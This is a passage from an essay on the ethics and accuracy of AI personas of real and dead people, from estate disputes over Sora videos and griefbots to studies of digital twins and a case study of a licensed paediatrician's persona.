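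Rosenberg objects that this put the work on the estates. Someone had to notice the videos, prove their authority to represent the dead person, and write to OpenAI. A family without a lawyer might never do so, and many historical figures have no organised estate. The offer also let estates block all videos of a person but not particular ones, so an estate could stop the racist clips only by also blocking a history teacher's careful reconstruction of a speech.

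King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister, wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." Foolishness is often protected speech, so this can't be the legal test. Her claim that her father's image was not in the public domain has more legal support. In a 1982 case about a company selling plastic busts of King, Georgia's supreme court held that the right of publicity survives death even if the person never used their fame commercially. Bernice King also said that many states let estates keep control for up to 100 years, but only a few, including Indiana, allow that long.

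OpenAI would have done better to start from the opposite default for dead people whose close family are still alive, and refuse, unless the estate agreed, to make realistic videos in which the dead person says things they never said. It could still have allowed cartoons, obvious satire and actors in costume. NPR (2026) reported that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union, which also complained about videos of the children's television host Mister Rogers.

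OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and said in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* that it would permanently delete the data tied to people's use of it. It let users export their videos first, which was fair to them, but it cannot delete the copies they kept or posted elsewhere. The company may also bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. If it does, estates that opted out in 2025 should not have to opt out again.

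### Who can speak for the dead?

OpenAI negotiated with the King estate, a company that hasn't always agreed with every member of King's family. In 2014 the estate sued his daughter Bernice for his Nobel medal and Bible, after her two brothers outvoted her on selling them. In 2018 it licensed part of one of his sermons for a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks, although elsewhere in that sermon King criticised advertisers for persuading people to buy cars to impress the neighbours. The King Center, the nonprofit that Bernice King runs, said publicly that neither she nor the center had approved the advertisement.

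Sometimes the owner is a stranger to the person who died. Marilyn Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. His later wife, Anna, inherited it and eventually sold control to the brand management company Authentic Brands Group. In 2024 that company and the startup Soul Machines presented "Digital Marilyn", a conversational avatar. Monroe died before anyone could have explained the idea to her, so nobody involved could have known whether she would have liked it.

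Robin Williams left his publicity rights to a charitable foundation and barred it from exploiting them for 25 years after his death, until August 2039. This restriction stops the foundation from licensing a Williams chatbot, but it does not bind anyone else. In August 2026 his three children revived his Instagram account to share authentic photographs and videos and to counter AI copies, according to Venzhega (2026) in the newspaper *Izvestia*.

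Dolly Parton expressed her wishes less formally, saying in 2023, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do." After her death in August 2026, AI-generated pictures, videos and songs appeared among the tributes, and her sister Stella asked people to stop posting them (Novak, 2026, *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop*). A sister may know best what the dead person wanted, even if she owns none of the rights.

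The NO FAKES bill lets people leave the right to control their digital replicas to someone in a will, but it doesn't require the new owner to respect what they said about replicas, and it should. A clear refusal made in life ought to bind heirs and buyers, because they hold the right only through the dead person. A casual remark in an interview is weaker evidence, but an owner who wants to override it should have some sign that the person later thought differently. If the person left no view, it makes sense to ask the heirs, who could reasonably allow a voice clone that reads the person's own letters. It would be less reasonable for them to allow a persona that gives new opinions on this year's election, because they don't know what the person would have thought.

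The public seems to favour putting the dead person's wishes first. The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki surveyed about 220 American adults about a digital copy of a young woman who had died. Some 58 per cent found it acceptable if she had agreed to it, and only 3 per cent if she had not. The sample was small, and people who have just lost someone might answer differently.

### Personas for the bereaved

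Most people who want to talk to a dead person have a family member in mind, such as their mother or husband, rather than a film star. Builders can make a persona of that person, often called a griefbot, from old messages and voicemails. The dead person's privacy matters here as much as their reputation, because the messages may contain things they told one child and kept from another. European data protection law offers little help, since it does not apply to the dead.

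There is little research on whether griefbots help. For *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots while grieving, some of them to simulate the person they had lost. The chatbots gave them someone to talk to and, in some cases, a chance to say things they had left unsaid. But all ten had chosen to use chatbots, so the interviews can't show how often the experience goes badly. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) found no study in which people talked to a clone of a particular person for weeks or months, as a widow would.

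In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska use invented cases to examine the conflicts. In one, an elderly parent secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a replica of themselves to comfort their adult children. After the funeral, the replica starts sending messages. One child ignores them and gets more. The other talks to it, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about wanting it to stop. The children cannot cancel the subscription because the contract was with the parent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend getting consent from the people who will talk to the replica as well as from the person it copies, and giving families a dignified way to retire it.

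If the dead person did not object to a persona, relatives who disagree about it may not need to settle on one answer. A widow who finds comfort in a private persona can keep it, and her son can refuse to hear from it, without either needing the other's permission. Publishing the persona would affect the whole family, so one relative's wish should not be enough. The operator also should not use it to sell anything, because a grieving person is in a poor position to resist a recommendation in their mother's voice.

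Strangers make personas of the dead too. Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In 2024 a Google alert led her father, Drew, to a Character.AI chatbot that somebody had made with her name and yearbook photograph. People had already held dozens of conversations with it. The NO FAKES bill would not have helped him, because the chatbot produced only text and the bill's initial ten years of protection after death would have ended in 2016. Character.AI deleted the chatbot under its own rule against impersonation after the family complained.

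## How closely can a model match what the person would say?

Permission granted in a licence or a will doesn't make a persona's answers accurate. Users ask about things the person never discussed, and a language model will usually produce a plausible answer anyway. A wrong answer misrepresents the person, even if everyone involved meant well.

Studies of imitation measure three abilities that are easy to confuse: reproducing a person's vocabulary, jokes and punctuation, predicting how they would answer a particular question, and detecting when the source material doesn't show what they think. Researchers have tested the first two a good deal and the third very little.

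### Fooling a person's friends

Wellyanto and colleagues tested their clone, which draws on ten years of an author's private messages, with a harder version of the Turing test. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players. One is the target, whom the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator. They discuss an odd problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator guesses which player is the target. Players can't ask personal questions unrelated to the topic, because a question about a birthday present, for example, would end the game at once.

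Ten groups of three friends first played without any AI. The interrogators guessed right in 17 of 30 rounds, barely better than chance. People can therefore struggle to recognise a friend in a short text chat even when the impersonator is human, so fooling them is not very strong evidence that a clone closely matches the person.

The AI study used 20 other people, all men who had known the author for two to thirteen years. Nobody told them that one player was a machine. The clone ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now old. Its prompt contained relevant old messages, the author's personality test scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

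Interrogators chose the clone over a friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author over the clone in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the study can't show that the clone beats a friend or loses to the author. The author was also handling two chats at once when he competed against the clone. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI.

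The clone's mistakes are more informative than its scores. It overdid the author's style by using too many emojis, and it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, though he usually saves it for the end. It brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, for no clear reason. Wellyanto and colleagues found that it seldom invented facts but also rarely used the ones it had. One friend recognised the real author by a mention of New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The clone was given the same exchange but didn't follow up on it.

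The clone was also too agreeable. When one participant called it incompetent, it ignored the insult, which seemed suspicious because the author "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues suspect that the prompt partly caused this by telling the model to stay on topic. For the person portrayed, this fault is worse than the emojis, because a persona that avoids arguments may go along with whatever the user believes. But rescuing an elephant reveals little about anyone's opinions, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the clone knew the author's politics.

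### Fooling strangers

Strangers are easier to convince than friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's messages to build several imitations with a small language model. Judges ranked the volunteer's real replies against the imitations on 60 prompts, half small talk and half questions of opinion. Seven friends of the volunteer put the real replies first most often. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies.

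Strangers clearly preferred one imitation, an unadapted model with a memory of the old messages, to the real person, but friends found imitations of that kind the least convincing. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, but it suggests that a company testing a persona on the general public could pick the wrong version.

In one example from the study, when asked about films, one version of the volunteer liked mysteries and science fiction, another preferred action and fantasy such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and a third named *Interstellar*. Strangers can't help much because they have no reason to doubt any of these answers.

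In a 2023 experiment, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, with David Schwitzgebel, trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and mixed its answers with his own. Asked to pick Dennett's real answer out of five, experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time, while ordinary participants did little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Later work showed that an imitation built from far less material can convince the public.

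In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo imitate politicians and other guests on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. For each answer, they gave the model only the audience's question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated 520 real answers and 520 imitations, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The raters found the imitations more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real answers.

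That is partly a comparison between tidy prose and live speech. But participants gave real answers lower authenticity ratings when the researchers attached them to the wrong speaker, so they did not accept every answer as authentic.

Participants judged the content of the two answers to be different in 255 of the 520 pairs. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of those 255 and found 13 in which the imitation took a different stance from the real speaker. If that rate holds for all 255, about 13 per cent of all the imitations took a different stance, though with a sample of 50, anything from about 8 to 19 per cent would be plausible.

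In another 14 of the 50, the real speaker had dodged the question and the imitation answered it. The study doesn't count these as changes of stance, but a politician who had carefully avoided taking a position would probably mind them just as much. By the same calculation, they would add about 14 per cent.

Herbold and colleagues found no notable link between how authentic an imitation seemed and how well its content matched the real answer. An imitation can therefore convince strangers and still be wrong about some of the person's opinions. Strangers can't identify these errors by picking out the answers that sound least like the person.

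### Predicting a person's answers

Researchers can also work without judges by asking the model and the person the same questions and comparing their answers. The best-known early attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

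The model matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81.25 per cent of their own. The study's headline figure of 85 per cent is the first number divided by the second. This adjustment is fair, because a model can't be expected to predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. But the 85 per cent is easy to misread as the share of answers the model got right, when it got nearly a third of them wrong.

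Later work suggested that the result depended less on personal detail than it had seemed. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a revision of the study that year reports 83 per cent from interviews alone, 86 per cent with survey answers added, and 74 per cent from basic demographic facts. The two-hour life-story interviews therefore improved on demographics by nine points.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. The 1,784 participants in its 19 new studies had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and asked it to respond as that person on 164 measures, covering topics from sharing misinformation to hiring by algorithm.

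The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap measured as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. They also calculated a correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
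|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. With hundreds of extra answers, it was only 0.002 more accurate than with 14 demographic facts, a difference that is not statistically significant. The extra answers did help the model rank people, though a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better.

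The two studies seem to disagree partly because they calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues calculated it across many answers from the same person, so a model could score well by predicting the answers that are popular with everyone. Peng and colleagues calculated it across many people's answers to the same question, which tests whether the model can predict how one person differs from others. The second test matters more for a persona, because people don't pay to talk to a celebrity to hear opinions that everyone shares.

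The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. They expressed more trust in other people and more comfort with algorithmic hiring than the humans' answers did. The twins were more accurate for people who were well educated, well paid and politically moderate. A persona of someone with unusual views is therefore likely to be more conventional than the real person.

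Two papers from November 2026 support this. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an analysis by Florès in which twins built from the same 500-question survey scored 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with the person's own answers added. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether models could work out people's questionnaire answers from their writing. It warns that a low average error doesn't by itself show that a model is imitating individuals, because the model can achieve it by guessing close to the average for everybody. GPT-4 did better than that, but only for some traits.

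### Opinions newer than the source material

The people in these surveys were not famous, and a model may have much more information about a celebrity. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person. The oldest 80 per cent of each person's interviews served as source material, and the test questions came from the newest 20 per cent. This closely resembles the situation of a persona that keeps talking after its source material ends.

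For the 100 people with the most material, GPT-4.1 contradicted facts from the later interviews in 7 to 20 per cent of its answers when given only the person's name. The range is wide because three AI models judged the answers, and some were much stricter than others. With 1,000 of the person's earlier answers in the prompt, the rate fell to between 6 and 12 per cent. Earlier interviews helped more than a Wikipedia article did. But when Li and colleagues repeated some of the tests on all 1,000 people, most of whom had given fewer interviews, contradictions were 27 to 40 per cent more frequent. A persona of someone who has given few interviews is therefore likely to be worse. Contradictions were generally most common for people in film, television and music.

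A smaller model fine-tuned on each person's interviews came closer to their personality, but it contradicted the facts 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.8 per cent for a prompt with 100 sample answers. Here, too, a persona could become more recognisable while becoming less accurate.

The error rate for new opinions may be higher than these numbers. About 61 per cent of the questions in the collection concern the person's life story and career, which later interviews tend to cover again. The judges also recorded a contradiction only when an answer conflicted with a known fact, so if the model invented a view on something the person never mentioned, they counted the answer as neutral.

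None of these studies separately tests how well a model matches a person's responses to events after their last recorded statement, and there is good reason to expect it to do poorly. Brunet distinguishes someone's memories and dispositions, which a builder can copy, from the way experience changes them, which is much harder to copy. A persona built from a politician's prewar speeches has no record of how the war changed her mind.

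Brunet proposes judging a long-running clone by its "climate", meaning whether it gives the range of answers that the person might have given. A clone can meet this standard without predicting the person's answer on a particular occasion, just as a climate model can be good without predicting rain on a particular day. The standard is sensible for research, but it does little for the portrayed person, because each user hears one answer and takes it as that person's own.

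### Long conversations

A persona can also start well and get worse. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the instructions come at the beginning, so they lose influence as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models became steadily less faithful to their roles even in dialogues well within the length they could process.

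The topic of conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character in conversations on several topics, 100 on each, with a second AI playing the user. The model stayed close to that character during coding and writing but drifted a long way in conversations about emotional problems or philosophy. It hadn't been given a persona, so this is only indirect evidence about replicas of real people. Still, people want emotional conversations from a griefbot or from Delphi's replica of a sex therapist.

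Some lapses in a persona are sudden. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that lose the instructions anchoring their persona but keep the earlier conversation. Such an agent may still have access to the persona's details without speaking as that persona. After an obvious slip it can appear to return to normal, so a later reply that sounds right doesn't prove that the persona has recovered.

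A voice clone makes it harder to notice when the language model drifts from the person's views. If the model falls back on its own default opinions an hour into a call, the clone still sounds as much like the person as it did at the start.

Builders can reduce drift by reminding the model who it is supposed to be. *AI YOU Town* does this with a periodically refreshed summary, and reports better fidelity than a fixed prompt over 100 turns of role-play, with less drift in most of the models it tested. But this keeps the persona close to a written profile, so the persona will consistently repeat anything the profile gets wrong about the person.

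### Recognising an unknown view

The survey experiments required the model to answer every question, so they can't show whether it could distinguish a well-supported prediction from a guess. The imitations of *Question Time* guests suggest that a model often won't hold back when the real person would.

*AI YOU Town* comes closer to testing this. When it builds a profile of someone from their conversations, it leaves a field blank if there isn't enough evidence. For other fields it can give a set of possible values, which should include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time and did so 92 to 98 per cent of the time in its tests. This is encouraging, but the profile covers things like age, interests and personality, which are easier to infer than someone's opinion of a new law. A set can also meet the target by including too many values to be useful. And the portrayed person benefits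 only if the persona's replies make the profile's uncertainty clear to the user.

Tests of convincing imitation discourage builders from letting a persona admit it doesn't know. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends took vague and indirect answers as signs that something was wrong. A persona that said it had no idea what the author thought would have revealed itself as an imitation, even when that was the most accurate answer.

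Scoring could correct this. Li and colleagues included a multiple-choice quiz that gave one point for a right answer and deducted one point for choosing the opposite of the truth and half a point for other mistakes. This is better than only counting right answers, but the quiz had no option to decline. Suppose declining scored zero, a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost one point. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the threshold would be 90 per cent, which seems closer to what most people would want from a machine that gives opinions in their name.

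## Can a persona wrong someone who agreed to it?

Attributing a false opinion to someone without their permission is easy to object to, but it is harder to say what is wrong if they signed a licence and the operator is obeying it.

Suppose a paediatrician who writes books about children's sleep licenses her name, voice and writings to a parenting app. The app labels the persona as AI, and the licence lets it answer questions about sleep in healthy children under five. A father asks whether his baby can sleep in his bed. The paediatrician has never given parents a general answer to that, because she thinks it depends too much on the family. The persona says in her voice, "I usually recommend it." The app's operator has broken no term of the licence, so it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her.

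### The case for saying she has no complaint

The simplest view is that someone who signed and took the money can't complain as long as the other side keeps the bargain. People often lend their names to things they don't control. Chefs put theirs on restaurants where they rarely cook, and novelists sell film rights knowing the film may embarrass them. Part of the fee is for that risk. If the paediatrician could complain about every answer she disliked, the app would have offered her much less, or invented a doctor instead. She is also an adult with a lawyer, and it would be condescending to tell her she may not sell broad rights. An actor losing their voice to illness could sensibly sell a broad licence to provide for a family.

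The law professor Jennifer Rothman (2026) gives this view some support in *Reframing Deepfakes*, where she presumes that a fake is benign if the person depicted has authorised it and it deceives nobody. In the video for "Houdini", for example, Eminem dances with a younger digital version of himself. The app Speechify reads texts aloud in the voices of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. It may read out an article that Paltrow has never seen and would hate, but hardly anyone will think she wrote it, so her permission to use the voice seems enough.

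But Rothman does not think people should be free to sell everything. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* quotes her as saying that letting a company own someone's name, voice and likeness in perpetuity "violates our fundamental and constitutional right to liberty". John Stuart Mill argued similarly that a belief in freedom gives nobody a reason to enforce a contract in which a person sells themselves into slavery. This is a good argument against a licence that covers every use for ever. It hardly applies to the paediatrician, whose licence covers one subject for five years and who can still write and say what she likes, so any complaint she has must rest on something else.

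### Rothman's four kinds of deepfake

By a deepfake, Rothman means any fake picture, sound or performance of a person that seems to be a genuine recording of them. Two questions matter most in deciding whether the law should step in: whether the person authorised the fake, and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is authentic. Rothman sorts deepfakes into four kinds:

- **Unauthorised.** The person never agreed. In 2023 an AI-generated song called "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated Drake and The Weeknd, and listeners took it for a real release.
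- **Authorised.** The person agreed, as Eminem did. These fakes can still harm the public if they deceive it.
- **Deceptively-authorised.** Somebody has legal permission, but the person depicted "did not knowingly approve of the specific use".
- **Fictional.** The fake depicts nobody real. An example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actor.

People can end up in a deceptively authorised deepfake when they agree to one recording and a company later reuses it for something else, as in Rothman's main example, the two voice actors' case against Lovo. They can also end up in one when another person or company controls the rights to their identity. Copyright law sometimes allows a recording to be reused. In *Ahn v. Midway*, a 1990s case, a court let a games company put martial artists' recorded performances into a later version of a video game without asking them again. Ordinary people run a similar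 risk when they accept terms of service that let a platform modify whatever they upload.

Rothman argues that these fakes harm the person just as unauthorised ones do, and presumptively mislead the public about what the person approved. Her definition covers sounds and images, not typed personas, but the distinction applies equally well to them.

Read literally, the phrase about approving "the specific use" is too strict, because it would rule out every live persona, since nobody approves the individual replies. The paediatrician knowingly approved the use of her identity for unscripted answers about young children's sleep, but she never approved the statement that she usually recommends sharing a bed with a baby. The father can't tell that she didn't approve it. He hears her voice and knows that the app has her permission, so he reasonably concludes that the advice is hers too. The AI label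 doesn't correct this impression, because it covers only how the app produced the sound, not whether she agrees with the advice.

### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

The paediatrician might complain that she could not have known what she was agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) call this the "scope problem" in *Can AI be Consentful?*. Their example is a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobook narration. The resulting model could also produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice, and nobody could list every possible output in advance. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can agree to the initial use of their data but can't meaningfully consent to everything that use makes possible.

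Hate speech would breach a licence for audiobooks, so it is wrong on even the simplest view. The scope problem is more interesting for replies that stay inside the licence, like the one about the baby. Pistilli and Trevelin contrast AI with medicine, where a patient agrees to a specific procedure with known risks. But patients can't foresee the outcome either. If a surgeon says that an operation damages a nerve in one patient in fifty, a patient who goes ahead has accepted that risk without knowing whether their own nerve will be damaged.

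The paediatrician could accept the risk of invented opinions in the same way. The operator would have to test the persona against her known views and tell her, before she signed, how often it contradicted them or made one up. Studies of imitation suggest this could happen fairly often. If the operator never ran the test or withheld the result, the paediatrician's signature would cover much less than the contract implies. Consent is therefore possible despite the scope problem, but it depends on what the operator finds out and discloses.

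Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a "temporality problem". This is partly that someone's data is difficult to remove from a trained model, and partly that systems keep changing after people agree to them. If the app switches to a different language model in the third year, the persona that the paediatrician tried before signing no longer exists. She should be able to try the new version and refuse it.

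Their third worry is an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to something now reduces a person's freedom later. If the paediatrician changes her mind about night feeds, the persona may go on giving her old advice to many more parents than she meets herself, and people will ask why she contradicts herself. A book also links its author to old views, but it has a publication date, and readers expect authors to change their minds. Most serious commitments, including marriage and most jobs, limit later choices, so the trap isn't enough reason to stop everyone from agreeing to a persona. It is a good reason for short licences and a right to correct what the persona says.

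### Who decides what she thinks?

A different complaint is that the persona has decided what the paediatrician's opinions are, when only she can decide that. The Oxford philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that a deepfake can be wrong even when it harms nobody. He thinks people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others may use their image and over "the governance of our identity", and that a deepfake can subvert that interest.

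The paediatrician used that authority when she signed, but letting someone speak for you is different from letting them decide what you believe. A minister can correct a press secretary's mistake the same afternoon, and reporters know which of them is talking. A ghostwriter's client can read the draft. The paediatrician neither saw the answer nor had a chance to correct it, and no licence can make it true that she usually recommends sharing a bed.

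*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Maya, an invented designer who acquires an AI version of herself that answers emails and attends minor meetings. It commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. Maya wanted this help, and each message may look harmless, but over a few months her colleagues come to know a more agreeable Maya who doesn't exist. *Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025) similarly argues that the digital clones used in academic research oversimplify people. A clone of an expert can easily lose the expert's hesitation, and the paediatrician's refusal to give a general answer was part of her expertise.

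She may also have to respond, because people will assume that she stands by the advice if she stays silent. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen use the term "illocutionary wronging" for forcing people to deny or correct a fake by saying things they would rather not say. To disown the persona's answer, the paediatrician would have to talk publicly about bed-sharing, which she had deliberately avoided doing. Her consent makes this harder, because she can't say that she had nothing to do with the persona, as the target of a stranger's deepfake could. She has to explain that she agreed to it and took money for it but doesn't agree with what it said.

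An app that charges parents for a particular doctor's expertise can't fairly advertise its answers as hers and then, when one is wrong, say that everybody knew they weren't. A defender of the simplest view therefore can't convincingly reply that sensible adults know chatbots make things up, so nobody will really attribute the answer to her. That reply works for Speechify, which sells the sound of a voice. The app's operator could remove most of the complaint by making the persona distinguish what the doctor has written from what the model has inferred.

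If she had told the operator to treat whatever the persona said as her own view, she would have little to complain about on her own behalf. Some celebrities have roughly this arrangement with staff who write their social media posts. The father would still have a complaint, because he wanted a doctor's judgement and no doctor had made one.

### Degrading someone without deceiving anyone

Suppose a user persuades the paediatrician's persona to sob and beg forgiveness for killing a baby, then posts the recording, clearly labelled as AI. Nobody believes the paediatrician said this, so the recording doesn't mislead anyone about her opinions. Many people would still feel that the user had wronged her by using her voice this way.

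The law has long recognised interests of this kind. Goodyear (2026), in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, traces the right of publicity to the late nineteenth century, when portable cameras and mass media made it easy to spread someone's picture without their permission. The right was meant to protect dignity as well as income. Rothman likewise says that unauthorised deepfakes can humiliate and degrade people even when they don't deceive the public, though the scale of the harm may differ.

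The paediatrician did authorise a persona, but her permission may not extend to this use of it. In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that agreeing to an act doesn't entail agreeing to a picture of it, and that turning an ordinary picture into pornography requires fresh consent. A change of setting alone can do this. Benn cites the philosopher Michael Rea's observation that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* but would have been in *Hustler*. By the same reasoning, permission for the persona to answer parents' questions isn't permission for it to perform a humiliating scene, even if a carelessly written contract fails to exclude one.

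By default, an operator should read a general licence as excluding degrading uses, and should ask the person separately if it wants them. A comedian, for example, might happily agree to a persona that users can insult.

It is much more doubtful that such a use could wrong someone who had specifically agreed to it. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing, a bar entertainment, on the ground that it violated human dignity, even though Manuel Wackenheim, the man being thrown, had consented. He objected that the ban had taken away his job and that having a job was part of his dignity. It is hard to see how a court protects someone's dignity by overruling him about it. There may be other reasons to restrict degrading personas, such as their effect on how people treat women or disabled people, but those reasons don't give the person who agreed a complaint.

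### Tests for a permissible duplicate

Philosophers have tried to combine considerations like these into general tests for "digital duplicates", their term for AI recreations of real people. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed the best-known one in 2024, the Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle. They wanted conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. On their principle, it is permissible to create and use a duplicate if:

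- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some positive value;
- people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
- the situation doesn't require the real person to be present.

Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough. A duplicate that fails one of them may still be acceptable. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies the principle to digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony and offers the analysis as a blueprint for other fields, so it is reasonable to try the principle on a licensed expert.

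The paediatrician's persona does worst on consent, although a lawyer negotiated her contract. Danaher and Nyholm want the person to know who is making the duplicate and why, to be able to try it and veto it before release, and to keep the right to withdraw at any time. An ordinary five-year licence doesn't include that right to withdraw. They also want fresh consent whenever the operator plans to change the duplicate's form or use, so switching to a new language model would require it.

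The persona has some value, since it can help exhausted parents at three in the morning. It also meets the transparency condition, because the app labels it as AI. But that condition is too weak for a persona based on an expert. The father knew he was talking to a duplicate and was still misled about what the doctor thought. A better condition would also require the persona to make clear which opinions are the doctor's.

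Danaher and Nyholm suspect that reducing the risks is the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. By default, they make whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects responsible for this, which here is the operator. For example, the operator could test the persona on contested questions and stop it from recommending doses of medicine. Danaher has been cautious in practice too, and declined the opportunity to duplicate himself, according to Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*.

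A general question about naps doesn't require the real doctor's presence, but one of her own patients, worried about test results, is entitled to expect her and not the persona. The licence should therefore keep the persona out of her clinic, even if the clinic would find it convenient to use there.

The persona nearly passes, and would pass with an exit clause, serious testing and honest attribution. The principle is useful because it shows what to change, but it provides no way to make the operator change it. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* makes this criticism, calling ethical discussion of duplicates "indispensable, but not sufficient". It proposes combining Danaher and Nyholm's conditions with enforceable legal rights and technical systems for controlling the data. That seems right, since a right to withdraw gives little protection if the operator can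 ignore it.

Nyholm later took a different approach with 22 other researchers. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea et al., 2026) recommends judging each duplicate as a tool for a particular context, using a two-tier framework based on harm and proportionality. Permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access all count, but their relative weight can differ between contexts such as medicine and entertainment. This handles some cases better than a single list. For example, an invented opinion matters less from a comedian's persona than from a doctor's, so an operator could reasonably take more care with the doctor's.

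Weighing benefits against objections is dangerous for the portrayed person because she is only one person. If the app helps 100,000 parents, their benefit could seem to outweigh the paediatrician's objection to almost anything. Her consent works better as a condition that the operator must meet before anyone weighs the benefits. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest a good form for it, "scoped delegation", in which permission is tied to a purpose and the person can inspect and revoke it. Maya's twin would need separate authorisation to go from drafting emails to accepting contracts. Likewise, the paediatrician's persona would need separate permission to go from explaining her books to giving opinions on new questions.

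### Can the model itself owe her anything?

The operator and the developer can clearly have obligations to the paediatrician. But a language model produced the sentence about the baby, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have obligations.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can do good or evil without having a mind, even if it makes no sense to hold it responsible. Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that computer systems belong to the moral world but are not moral agents, because their only intentions to act are those that designers and users give them. A current model, however, can explain why a false quotation would hurt someone and change its answer accordingly, which looks more like responding to a moral reason than anything a computer did in 2006. The model may still only be imitating, very well, people who respond to reasons, and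 there is no agreed way to tell.

The paediatrician's complaint doesn't depend on the answer. Bonagiri and colleagues say that a person's cognitive twin matters ethically, whether or not it is sentient, because people treat what it says as evidence of what the person thinks.

If only people and companies can have obligations, it is hard to stop each company from blaming another. Pistilli and Trevelin call this "responsibility diffusion". The operator can say that it never wrote the sentence, the developer that it never chose the doctor, and the voice supplier that it only pronounced the words. The fair solution is for each to answer for what it controlled. The operator chose the subjects and decided to present every answer as the doctor's own. The developer influenced how readily the model invents opinions and whether an operator can instruct it to invent them. Bonagiri and colleagues want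 records showing whether a statement came from the person or the twin, which would at least let the paediatrician prove that the statement wasn't hers.

If a model can have obligations, it is in something like the position of a human impersonator whom the app hires to play the doctor on a telephone line. The employer may choose the subjects and the tone. But if it tells the impersonator to make up medical opinions for a real doctor, the impersonator shouldn't do it, and following a script is a poor excuse. The employer would also be at fault, so a duty on the model wouldn't reduce what the companies owe.

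In the father's conversation, both accounts lead to the same conduct. The model should tell him what the paediatrician has written about safe sleep, without inventing a recommendation from her, and should refuse to perform the begging scene. This is because the companies act through the model, and any obligations the model had of its own would be to the same woman, for the same reasons.

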